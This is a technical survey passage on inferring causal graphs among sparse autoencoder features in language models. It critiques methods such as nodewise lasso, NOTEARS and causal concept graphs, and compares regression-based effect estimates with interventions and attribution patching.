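Features in the same layer have no order, so another approach connects them without arrows. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) does this for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. It first screens for pairs of features with enough joint activity. It then uses *nodewise lasso*, which regresses each feature on the candidates left after screening, with a penalty on the weights. Finally, it compares the edges with those found in randomized data.

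When one variable in Gaussian data is regressed on all the others, a zero weight on another variable means that the two are independent given the rest. The graph of nonzero weights differs from the skeleton that PC estimates. In the refusal example, the danger feature B and the refusal-rule feature C are independent, so PC correctly leaves them unconnected. But both cause the refusal score Y, and nodewise regression holds Y fixed. This gives B and C a partial correlation of −0.23 given A and Y, which adds an edge between them. An edge in a nodewise regression graph can therefore join two causes of the same variable even when neither affects the other and they have no common cause.

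A LessWrong post, *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, uses a very similar procedure on 131,000 features from layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B:

1. Calculate the correlation of each pair of features and keep the strongest candidates for each feature.
2. Run the lasso for each feature on its candidates, and keep an edge only if each feature selects the other.
3. Repeat with 30 random samples of text. For each sample, also run the procedure on data in which every feature's values have been shuffled separately.
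4. Keep the edges that recur more often than the shuffled data would predict.

The repetition matters a great deal:

| Samples in which an edge appears | Edges found | Edges expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| at least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| at least 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| at least 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| all 30 | 302 | 0 |

About 96% of the edges that appear at least once could be due to chance, compared with 3.5% of those that appear twice. The 57,047 recurring edges average fewer than one per feature. The 302 most stable edges join 227 features, including small groups for possessive pronouns, forms of "to be" and the phrase "has been". Many of the smallest groups seem to consist of duplicates of a single feature.

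Shuffling each feature separately destroys every dependence between features, not only the conditional ones, so comparing against shuffled data can show that two features are related, but not that they are still related once the others are held fixed. If a common cause of two features is missing from the candidates, the edge between them will be much stronger than in the shuffled data and will recur in every sample. The post also warns that the activations are not Gaussian and that its graph refines the correlations it began with.

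The conference paper reports that its graphs are sparse, stable under resampling and organized into groups of related features. Neither raw correlations nor the similarity of the features' directions explains the graphs well, so the regression seems to add information. The researchers also compared general web text with WMDP-bio, a data set about hazardous biology. Some of the structure appeared in both and some in only one, as one would expect if many edges describe which subjects occur together in a body of text.

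### How NOTEARS chooses directions

NOTEARS tries to learn arrows without being given an order. Zheng and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)* includes a script for running it on transformer components. With n observations of d variables in a matrix X, it minimizes

(1/2n)‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁ subject to tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0

This is nearly the CircuitLasso objective, but the constraint forbids only cycles. W∘W is W with every weight squared, so no entry is negative. The kth power of this matrix has a positive number on its diagonal exactly when some node can reach itself in k steps. The exponential adds up all the powers, so its trace (the sum of the diagonal) equals d only when the graph has no cycles. The trace changes smoothly with the weights, so a computer can search for a graph by gradient descent instead of trying graphs one at a time.

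The squared error makes the result depend on the units of measurement. Take the features A and B from the refusal example, with a correlation of 0.8. If A causes B, the graph explains none of A's variance and leaves 36% of B's unexplained. If B causes A, it is the other way round. Ignoring the penalty, the total unexplained variance is

Var(A) + 0.36 Var(B) for A → B

Var(B) + 0.36 Var(A) for B → A

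When both variances are 1, both totals are 1.36, so the method can't distinguish the two directions. Doubling the values of B raises its variance to 4 and changes the totals to 2.44 for A → B and 4.36 for B → A, so the method selects A → B. Halving the values of B instead changes the totals to 1.09 and 0.61, so the method selects B → A. The arrow always points to the variable with the larger variance, because explaining 64% of a larger variance reduces the error more.

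Sorting variables by variance can recover their causal order in simulated data, where variance often grows with each causal step. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* cites a 2021 study by Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, who found that this sorting often did as well as NOTEARS-type methods on standard benchmarks. CircuitLasso doesn't rely on variance for the order because it takes the order from the language model's architecture.

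Such methods are poorly suited to SAE features. A feature's scale is partly a convention, because an SAE can double the feature's values and halve the length of its direction without changing the reconstruction. Even if all features fire with the same strength s, a feature that fires on a share p of tokens has a variance of s²p(1 − p), so common features have larger variances than rare ones, and NOTEARS will tend to draw arrows from rare features to common ones. Giving every feature a variance of 1 removes this bias, but in the two-variable example it also removes the only thing that distinguished the two causal directions.

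### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, used this kind of method to study reasoning in GPT-2 Medium. They averaged the activations in layer 12 over each prompt and trained an SAE with 256 features, of which 13 fire on each prompt. They then learned a graph over the 64 features that fired most often, using 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks. Their objective is

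‖C − CW‖² + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂[tr(e^(W∘W)) − 64]

where C holds the feature activations. They attribute the last term to DAGMA, a later method, but it is the NOTEARS constraint turned into a penalty. They describe no step that puts the features on a common scale, so differences in variance could account for many of the arrows.

The graphs have between 226 and 260 edges. To test whether these edges are causal, Meherab and his colleagues introduced the *causal fidelity score*. For each feature i, they take the set Dᵢ of features that i points to with a weight above 0.01. They set i to zero and measure the average change in the predicted activations of those features:

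Δᵢ = average over j in Dᵢ of ‖[CW]ⱼ with cᵢ = 0 minus [CW]ⱼ‖₁

The score is the average of 20 ratios comparing Δ for the 20 features with the most outgoing edges to Δ for 20 features chosen at random. This average was 5.65. Choosing features by variance instead of outgoing edges gave 3.38, and choosing them by activation size gave 2.48.

The equation shows that the ablation takes place inside the fitted model and not in GPT-2. The prediction for feature j is [CW]ⱼ = Σₖ cₖWₖⱼ, and setting cᵢ to zero removes only the term cᵢWᵢⱼ. Feature activations are never negative, so

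Δᵢ = (sum of feature i's activations) × (average of Wᵢⱼ over Dᵢ)

Every term on the right-hand side is known once the regression has been fitted, so Δᵢ is computed without running GPT-2 with a feature removed. A weight that reflects only a shared topic therefore raises Δᵢ as much as one that reflects a real effect. Removing a feature in GPT-2 itself would not support these edges either, because features in the same layer are not computed from one another.

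The ratios have a further problem. A random feature with no outgoing edges has nothing to change, so its Δ is zero. The formula replaces any Δ below 0.001 with 0.001 to avoid dividing by zero, then limits each ratio to 10. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that random features often have no outgoing edges and that many ratios reach the limit. They conclude that 5.65 is a lower bound. But a ratio of 10 in these cases means only that the fitted graph gives one feature edges and the other none. Suppose all features with outgoing edges had exactly the same Δ, large enough to reach the limit against a feature without any. If a share p of the random features had no outgoing edges, the score would be

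10p + (1 − p)

which is 5.65 when p is 52%.

The random baseline is also hard to explain. Comparing random features with other random features gave an average ratio of 1.03, which the paper cites as a sign that the score is well calibrated. If features often have no outgoing edges, these ratios should jump between 0 and 10, and an average of 20 of them should vary widely between runs, but the reported standard deviation is only 0.03.

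Such structure can be tested in the network itself. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues grouped SAE features that fire together on a handful of prompts, then ablated and amplified the groups in the model. Removing the group for a country or for a relation such as "capital city" changed the answers in predictable ways. Amplifying a country group and a relation group together produced the answer that fits the new combination. These interventions are evidence that the groups, which were found by observation, affect the model's answers. The evidence applies to whole groups and doesn't show which features inside a group affect which others.

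*When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) learns the graph while training the SAE, so that the graph shapes the features. It reports that adding or ablating these features works substantially better than with conventional SAEs. This suggests that learned structure can improve a dictionary of features, but successfully ablating a feature doesn't confirm that its edges in the graph are correct.

### Relations between tokens

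The graphs so far ignore token positions or treat each text as a single row. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, model how features at one token relate to features at later ones. If zₜ holds the features at token t, their model is

zₜ = B₁zₜ₋₁ + B₂zₜ₋₂ + … + Mzₜ + εₜ

The matrices B₁, B₂ and so on hold the time-delayed relations, M holds the relations within a token, and the noise terms in εₜ are independent. The model's activations are a linear function of zₜ. Training finds the features and their relations together by minimizing

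reconstruction error + α‖ε‖₁ + β(‖B₁‖₁ + ‖B₂‖₁ + … + ‖M‖₁)

The middle term corresponds to noise with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. With Gaussian noise, it would be impossible to identify one set of features from the data, because independent Gaussian variables with equal variance look the same after any rotation. LiNGAM also relies on non-Gaussian noise to infer causal directions.

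Song and his colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the data determine the graph and also the features, up to their order and scale. Every combination of feature values must be possible, and earlier features must influence the distribution in sufficiently varied ways. The graph must be sparse enough that no feature has a neighbour that is also connected to all of the feature's other neighbours. Two connected features at the same token must also have different causes at earlier tokens.

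The main examples don't meet the first condition because they use 3,072 features for Pythia-160M, whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions. A linear encoder cannot make 3,072 features vary freely when they all depend on the same 768 numbers. The researchers also trained a version with 768 features, which they describe as the one that matches the theory.

On synthetic data that follow the model, the method recovers the features with a mean correlation of about 0.9 for up to 1,024 dimensions. An earlier method with similar guarantees ran out of memory above 200 dimensions. The researchers then tried text with known patterns, such as court rulings in which "APPEALS" near the beginning leads to "AFFIRMED" near the end. The weight for this relation was 19.95 times the standard deviation of all the weights, compared with 0.54 times for an ordinary SAE followed by a regression. This comparison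 may overstate the new method's advantage, because its penalty shrinks most weights towards zero, which reduces the standard deviation and raises the ratio.

In general text, the strongest relation Song and colleagues list runs from words about official institutions ("senate", "state") to formal verbs ("deny", "order"), with a weight of 0.99. Another runs from nationalities to the nouns that follow them, with a weight of 0.81. The weights within a token are much smaller, at 0.23 or less. They treat the relations' agreement with familiar patterns of language as validation.

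The graph is better evidence about language than about Pythia. All its features come from one layer, and a feature in that layer cannot affect the same layer at a later token while the model reads a fixed text, because information from earlier tokens reaches that layer only through lower layers. The arrow from "appeals" to "affirmed" therefore describes how court documents proceed. The model may well use this regularity, but showing that would require a graph across layers or an intervention.

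### Whether the same features come back

A graph over features is of limited use if training the SAE again produces different features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, measure this by pairing each feature from one run with a feature from another. They choose the pairing that makes the directions as similar as possible overall, then average the absolute cosine similarities:

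PW-MCC = (1/m) Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)|

where m is the number of features and d′ᵢ is the partner of dᵢ. A score of 1 means that both runs found the same directions. Earlier work had found that as few as 30% of the features from standard SAEs recur. TopK SAEs reached 0.80 on Pythia-160M. The researchers had selected the training settings that gave the highest score, so an SAE tuned for something else might do worse.

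In theory, TopK SAEs should be more consistent across training runs. If no two different combinations of k features produce the same activation vector, and the SAE perfectly reconstructs a sufficiently varied data set, then only one dictionary fits, up to order and scale. Real SAEs leave reconstruction errors, so this result doesn't apply to them exactly. Dictionary size also affects consistency. In a simulation with 80 true features and an SAE with 160, each run matched the true features with a score of 0.95, but two runs matched each other with a score of only 0.77, because the extra features gave the SAE several equally good ways to represent the same thing.

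Rare features recur less reliably:

| Firings per million tokens | Features | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

About 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, and a language model rated how close their descriptions were in meaning at 8.3 out of 10 on average. The other 17% scored 4.1 or lower. An edge can recur only if both of its features do. If features recurred independently, 69% of edges would have a good match at both ends, and 40% of five-feature chains, such as the one for "-self" in GPT-2 small, would have a good match at every step. These are upper limits on how much of a graph would recur, because the edges themselves could still differ between runs.

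Meherab and colleagues describe their graphs as stable across random seeds, but they report variation between seeds only for the fidelity score. Two graphs with no edge in common could have the same score. A more convincing check would match features between runs, then count how many edges reappear. Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 2*, similarly recommends finding consistent features first, then the relations between them, then testing both with interventions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also recommends reporting stability across seeds and treating any set of SAE features as one valid approximation among several.

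Common features are the easiest to reproduce across SAE training runs, but rare ones may matter more. A feature for a common word ending will probably reappear in the next run, while one for a rare kind of dangerous request may fire on only a token or two per million. Features that rare have an average similarity of 0.51. An auditor who retrains the SAE may therefore find no matching feature to attach the old edges to.

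## Whether observed activations determine the effect of an intervention

Even if every training run produced the same features and the same graph, the graph could still predict the effects of interventions badly. Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's *causal ladder*, which sorts questions by the evidence they require, to describe the difference between observing and intervening. The first rung is association, the second is intervention, and the third is the counterfactual, such as whether a higher activation of some feature would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that it answered.

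Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half were worded in a way that could suggest a higher rung than the method supported. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use loosely. An intervention such as patching a component can show that changing it is enough to shift the output, but not that the component is necessary, because another pathway may have the same effect.

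The ladder allows us to infer effects from observation if assumptions supply what the data lack. PC and IDA depend on such assumptions. Guo and colleagues examine what one can establish from a log of activations and outputs under much weaker assumptions.

### Models that agree on every recorded prompt

Let H hold a prompt's activations at one layer, and let F(H) be the output that the later layers compute from them, here the log-probability of the correct answer. An intervention adds an edit Δ(H) to the activations. In steering, the edit is the same for every prompt, while in ablation it depends on how strongly the feature fires. The quantity that Guo and colleagues want to know is the *intervention attribution*,

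α = average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

where the gradient ∇F(H) is the rate at which the output changes with each activation. This is a first-order approximation to the average effect of the edit, and it is accurate when the edit is small.

Their Proposition 1 constructs a second model that fits the same log. Let V be the space spanned by the differences between recorded activations. Choose any vector ζ perpendicular to V, pick one recorded activation x₁, and define

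F*(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

On every recorded prompt, x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and F* gives the same output as F. Every correlation, independence test, regression and graph computed from the log is therefore the same. But the average effect of the intervention differs by ū · ζ, where ū is the average edit. If ū is not in V, changing ζ can make this difference any number, so the log doesn't even determine whether the effect is positive or negative.

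Suppose the log contains two prompts, with activations (0, 0) and (1, 0) and outputs 0 and 1. The functions F = x₁ and F* = x₁ + 5x₂ both fit the log. Steering that adds 1 to x₂ has no effect on the output under F but raises it by 5 under F*. When F is linear, this is the problem of fitting a regression with more variables than observations.

How much this matters depends on how much variation the log contains. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within *strata*, groups with the same task, answer and length. No stratum used to evaluate the methods had more than eleven prompts, so V had at most ten dimensions. At the median, at least 99.94% of a steering edit's length lay outside V. This figure mostly reflects the small size of the strata, because Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 numbers per token, and a random direction in that space has about 99.9% of its length outside any given ten-dimensional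 subspace.

A log of a million varied tokens would normally span all the dimensions at a given position, and Proposition 1 would then leave no edit's effect there undetermined. However, spanning the space is not always enough to determine the effect of an edit. For example, points on the unit circle span the plane, but adding t(x₁² + x₂² − 1) to F changes its slope across the circle by 2t without changing any output on the circle. To predict the effect of moving off the circle, we would have to assume something about F, such as a limit on how sharply it curves.

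This problem affects edits less when they stay close to natural activations. If a feature is sometimes on and sometimes off while the other activations are nearly the same, the log contains something close to a comparison of the model before and after an ablation. Following Che and Li's advice to intervene at natural values therefore also makes effects easier to predict from observation.

The proposition may also allow too many alternatives. It assumes that nothing we know about F rules out adding a linear function to it, but the later layers of a transformer have a specific form. An auditor who knew the architecture could perhaps exclude some alternatives, though many would probably remain because billions of weights would be unknown.

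### Three differences between a regression and an intervention

Guo and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies however large the log is. It concerns the usual way of turning an association into a predicted effect, which is to fit a linear regression, or *probe*. Let the feature's score be d · h, the amount of its direction d in the activation vector at the last token. Regressing the output on this score gives a slope β. Multiplying β by the average change that an intervention makes to the score gives the regression's prediction, ρ. The theorem states that

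ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

The terms are easiest to understand for steering by one unit along d, where ρ = β. Let γ be the average gradient, and let v be the average change in each activation when the score rises by one unit in ordinary text.

- The *Stein residual* is β − v · γ. It compares the slope across prompts with the slope that the average gradient implies for the same variation.
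- The *omitted-variable term* is (v − d) · γ. It compares what changes along with the score in ordinary text with what the intervention changes.
- The *edit-gradient covariance* measures whether the model is more sensitive on prompts where the edit is larger. It is zero for steering, because the edit is always the same, but usually not for ablation.

Guo and colleagues give an example of each:

| Activation | Output | Edit | Regression predicts | Attribution | Source of the gap |
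|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | Stein residual of −2 |
| (X, X) | x₂ | add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | omitted-variable term of 1 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | covariance of −0.5 |

In the second example, H = (X, X), but the model uses only the second coordinate. Regressing the output on x₁ gives a slope of 1. When x₁ rises by one unit in ordinary text, x₂ does too, so v = (1, 1). The edit changes only x₁, so d = (1, 0), and the gradient is γ = (0, 1). The Stein residual is 1 − (1, 1) · (0, 1) = 0, and the omitted-variable term is (0, 1) · (0, 1) = 1, which is the whole gap between the slope of 1 and the edit's effect of d · γ = 0. The two income variables in the census data have the same copy problem.

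In the third example, the regression correctly predicts the effect of the actual ablation. Setting x to 0 changes the output by 0 on half of the prompts and by −1 on the other half, an average of −0.5. The attribution is −1 because it extrapolates from the gradient at x = 2, where the curve is steepest. A gap between ρ and α therefore doesn't always mean the regression is wrong, and only experiments can show which is closer to the effect of a large edit.

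### Gaussian and sparse activations

The Stein residual vanishes if the activations are jointly Gaussian. Its name comes from Charles Stein's identity for a normal variable X and a smooth function f:

cov(X, f(X)) = Var(X) × average of f′(X)

Dividing both sides by Var(X) gives the regression slope on the left, so the slope equals the average gradient even when f is curved. For f(x) = x³ and a standard normal X, both are 3. In the table's first example, X also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 but isn't normally distributed. The average gradient is still 3, but the slope is 1.

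The residual also vanishes if F is linear, which is why IDA's regressions work in linear models with any noise distribution. In a language model with SAE features, F is nonlinear and the activations are not Gaussian, so neither condition removes the residual. The shape of the distribution then affects the estimated effects directly, as well as the independence tests used to find the graph.

Suppose a feature x equals 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and the output is x². The regression slope is 100/10 = 10, but the average gradient is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, so using the slope to predict the average effect of a small steering edit on all tokens would overstate it fifty times. Ablating the feature on a token where it fires changes the output by −100. The slope predicts this exactly, whereas the gradient on that token predicts −200. If nothing else influences the output, regression on an on-off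 feature therefore predicts the effect of ablation well but the effect of gentle steering poorly.

Sparsity also makes the Stein residual harder to estimate. In Guo and colleagues' simulations, 95% confidence intervals for the residual contained its true value 96–97% of the time for Gaussian activations, but only 82–84% of the time for sparse ones.

### What this implies for IDA

Guo and colleagues do not discuss IDA, but their decomposition extends to it. IDA's regression step adds the parents of X as further variables, and the theorem covers regressions on several scores at once, as long as each is a linear function of the activations. (Thresholded SAE activations are not, so one would have to use the unthresholded scores.)

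Adjusting for the right parents removes the variation that X shares with other variables through common causes. This brings v closer to d and shrinks the omitted-variable term, although adjusting for the wrong variables can make that term larger. Adjustment does not remove the Stein residual in general, because the regression still fits a straight line to a curved function. The edit-gradient covariance depends only on the edit and the model, so the choice of parents does not affect it.

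IDA's list of possible effects is subject to both of these errors, because IDA estimates each effect with a regression that assumes linearity. The true effect can therefore lie outside IDA's range even if the equivalence class is correct. The adjustment formula from the refusal example would avoid the Stein residual when predicting an ablation, but it requires both tokens with X on and tokens with X off for each combination of parent values.

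Such tokens may be scarce. Guo and colleagues estimated how much a typical selected feature's score overlaps with the other directions that active features span. The median variance inflation factors were between 78 and 142, so the other directions predict about 99% of the score's variance. If IDA had to adjust for many of those directions, only about 1% of the variance would remain for estimating the effect.

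The choice of regression variables can also change the sign of an estimate. When Guo and colleagues added the feature's scores at other token positions, the coefficient changed sign in 108 of 361 feature–task pairs. This isn't a test of IDA, because they did not choose the added variables as causal parents.

### The gap in four language models

Guo and colleagues measured these errors in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model. They tested eleven tasks, including naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others to evaluate the predictions. For the main selection, they used FDFI, an observational method that scores a feature's importance while allowing for its dependence on other features.

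The first column of numbers in the table below is for steering, and the others are for ablating one feature at a time. The sign columns include only ablations that had an effect. The errors are mean absolute errors, in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

| Model | Median size of attribution relative to regression slope | Sign correct, gradient | Sign correct, regression | Error, gradient | Error, regression |
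|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The regression predicts signs less accurately than a coin toss, mainly because it often predicts exactly zero, which the comparison counts as wrong. It uses a feature's score only at the last token, and many features fire only on earlier ones. A log can include every token, so this weakness is specific to that regression. When Guo and colleagues averaged each feature over the prompt instead, the share of features whose ablation did not change the regression's prediction fell from 9–53% to at most 2%. The averaged regressions still gave the opposite sign to the attribution in 16–54% of cases, and typically overstated its size by a factor of 3 to 18.

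The small strata also exaggerate the difference in size. A slope estimated from a few prompts is noisy, and the noise tends to increase its absolute value. When Guo and colleagues simulated the case where every true slope equalled the attribution, noise alone produced median ratios of 7–23%. The observed ratios of 2.8–4.6% are lower, so the gap is real, but it should be smaller in a much larger log. Only 227 of the 756 gaps were individually statistically significant.

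The best evidence on signs comes from the 141 pairs for which the slope and the attribution both differed significantly from zero. The two had opposite signs in 27 of these pairs (19%). Regression is therefore considerably more informative than the table suggests, but a researcher who relied on it would still steer some features the wrong way.

Guo and colleagues also chose sets of up to ten features by several methods and ablated them on new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression slopes in all 28 combinations of model and task, partly because only the attribution sets were chosen to maximize a predicted ablation effect. Attribution sets also had larger average effects than FDFI sets in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the interval for the average difference included zero when Guo and colleagues allowed for variation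 between tasks, and on Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had larger effects on average. An observational score can therefore sometimes select features about as well as gradients do, even though it cannot predict the size of their effects.

### Other comparisons with measured interventions

The clearest cases of features that predict something without affecting it come from small artificial models. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained two-block transformers on simple grammars. In a language of arithmetic expressions, one SAE feature fired exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. When they clamped this feature to zero or to plus or minus its largest observed magnitude, the model still wrote the right number of expressions in every reported example. Clamping a feature that fired on adjectives had no visible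 effect either. The models may have stored the same information elsewhere, in which case these features would resemble x₁ in the (X, X) example.

An intervention can also give a misleading null result. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched SAE features to known true features by the absolute value of their directional similarity, so a feature pointing the opposite way still counted as a match. Steering one such feature as if it were aligned had exactly zero effect because the output was already at its minimum. Matching features to concepts by the absolute value of their correlation would leave the same ambiguity about which way to steer.

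In larger models, what activates a feature can differ from what it makes the model write. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) listed the tokens that each Gemma 2 feature's direction most promotes and used the list to calculate two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on the list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the listed tokens. An early-layer feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, and strong steering with it made the model repeat "school". A late-layer feature for "hair" had a low input score and a high output score, and it steered the model well. Few features scored high on both.

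Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised performance on a steering benchmark from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare against earlier published results, which were lower than their own unfiltered ones. Their input score describes only which text activates a feature, whereas PC and IDA would use the feature's relationship with the output. These results are therefore weaker evidence against PC and IDA than against choosing features by their top activating examples.

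Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether features that look separate can also be changed separately. They generated sentences with a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and made two of these concepts correlated through an unobserved common cause. By correlational measures, most features represented only one concept. But steering a feature generally changed several concepts, even when those concepts were uncorrelated in the SAE's training data. If faithfulness held, a feature that affected a concept in ordinary text would also be correlated with it. The discrepancy may have arisen because steering pushed the activations out of their natural range and created effects that do not occur in ordinary text.

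### When observational scores do find causes

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct will answer "True" or "False" when told to deceive. They ranked SAE features by how closely their directions matched the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 200 features on each list included 22 in common, compared with 2.4 expected by chance. Ablating features on both lists changed 13–27% of the answers. Ablating equally large sets of features that ranked high only on the probe list changed 6%, and ablating random sets changed 1%.

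These figures overstate the difference somewhat. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%, compared with 1% for random features.

The probe ranking also ignored how strongly each feature fires, which a log would record. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features using activations as well, ablating them changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 features closest to the probe's direction. Ablating 16 features shared with the gradient ranking changed 13%. Here a selection that used only the probe and recorded activations did at least as well as one that used the model's gradients.

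*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compares four observational scores for selecting features to steer with, such as the difference in a feature's average activation between desired and undesired outputs. For every score, steering with the top-scoring features worked better than not steering on all three tasks and both models. On Llama-2-7B, for example, selecting features by average activation raised the rate of avoiding toxic text from 63% to 81%.

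The exact ranking was less reliable. Liu and colleagues made 32 sets of features, each with the top 50 and another 50 drawn at random from the next 100. Some of these sets steered better than the original top 100. A few would probably do so by luck even if the scores were good on average, so this is only weak evidence against the scores. They suspect that SAEs split one concept into several similar features, some of which get low scores despite being useful for steering. Adding features whose directions were similar to those of the top-scoring features raised the average success rate in every comparison, usually by less than two percentage points.

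The effect of an intervention may be easiest to predict for very simple features. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for features tied to a single word by comparing each feature's direction with the model's word vectors. They could then guess each feature's effect before running any intervention. Ablating these features significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE. Because the selection used weights instead of recorded activations, the result is better evidence that effects can be predicted without intervention than that they can be inferred from recorded activations.

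The size of the effect also depended on the SAE. With the LlamaScope family, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96–98% of the time, which suggests that other features carried the same information. Features from a different family had more lasting effects on the same base model. Cho and colleagues found that the activation function alone did not explain the difference, and they suspect that it comes from how each family was trained. A feature's effect can therefore change when a researcher switches to another SAE for the same language model.

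## Predicting effects from gradients and weights instead

Someone with a language model's weights has every equation in the network and can differentiate it, so they can estimate the effects of interventions without running each one or inferring a causal graph. A biologist who wants to predict the effect of deleting a gene has no equations to work from.

### Attribution patching

Let m be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". Suppose an activation has the value a on one prompt and a′ on another. Attribution patching estimates the effect of copying a′ into the first run as

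estimated effect = ∇ₐm · (a′ − a)

where ∇ₐm is the gradient on the first prompt. This extends the tangent line at a as far as a′. For zero-ablation a′ is zero, and for an SAE feature the chain rule gives

estimated effect of ablating feature j = −zⱼ (∇ₕm · dⱼ)

If the output rises by 0.2 per unit along dⱼ and the feature fires at 3, the estimate is −0.6. One backward pass gives the gradient at every layer and token, so each further feature requires only a dot product. The average of this estimate over prompts is the intervention attribution that Guo and colleagues compared with regression.

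The estimate is wrong wherever the output curves between a and a′. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ = a′ − a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of m. Halving δ cuts the first term to a quarter, and the bound on the remainder to an eighth.

Gradient estimates can be badly wrong for attention. When a token attends to two earlier tokens, the attention weight on one of them is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. At a difference of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025. Patching the difference to −6 lowers the weight by 0.995, but the tangent line predicts a drop of 0.03. *AtP* (2024) identifies such saturation as one of two causes of false negatives, and recomputes the attention weights exactly before using gradients for the rest. The other cause is positive and negative effects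 that nearly cancel in the gradient. Randomly dropping parts of the backward pass can expose these effects.

Zhang and Wang measured the errors on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. The median relative error was 4–7% for attention heads but 42–45% for whole residual stream vectors. In GPT-2 small, one attention head ranked 7th with a true effect of 0.77, but attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.17 and ranked it 27th. Adding the second-order term, which takes one more backward pass per component, raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

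The estimates are much more accurate for SAE features. Zhang and Wang patched about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 small, and the estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.9996 or above, probably because a single feature is a small part of the activation vector, so δ is small. A few features with large effects can dominate such a correlation, so it is weaker evidence of accuracy for features with small effects. Marks and colleagues also found the estimates accurate for most features in Pythia-70M, but too low in the first feed-forward layer and the early residual stream. They switched to a slower version that evaluates the gradient at ten points between the two values.

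This accuracy can't be assumed for other components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true effects for the edges of a circuit and found an R² of only 0.27. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation (0.089) in one robot-control model, though the p-value implies that it compared only about 60 pairs of effects.

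A researcher with the weights can at least check the estimates by patching components exactly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives a GPT-2 example in which four components account for 80% of the total error. The paper's method patches a representative sample of components exactly and shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. It uses the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements in each 14,336-neuron layer of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same time to measure only the components with the largest estimates.

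Averaging over many prompts does not remove the errors, because a component's errors tend to have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues also learned a correction for each component from separate prompts. This correction cut the error of the averages by 75–79% on factual questions, but raised it by 52% when Qwen2.5-7B had to identify which of two people receives something. The team has not tested either correction on SAE features.

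### Reading connections from the weights

Gradients are computed for one prompt at a time, but the weights can suggest what a feature does in general. Multiplying the feature's direction dⱼ by the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores shows which tokens the feature promotes directly. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) combines this projection with a similar one for input tokens and tests the predicted effects by intervention. The direct projection leaves out the feature's effects through later layers.

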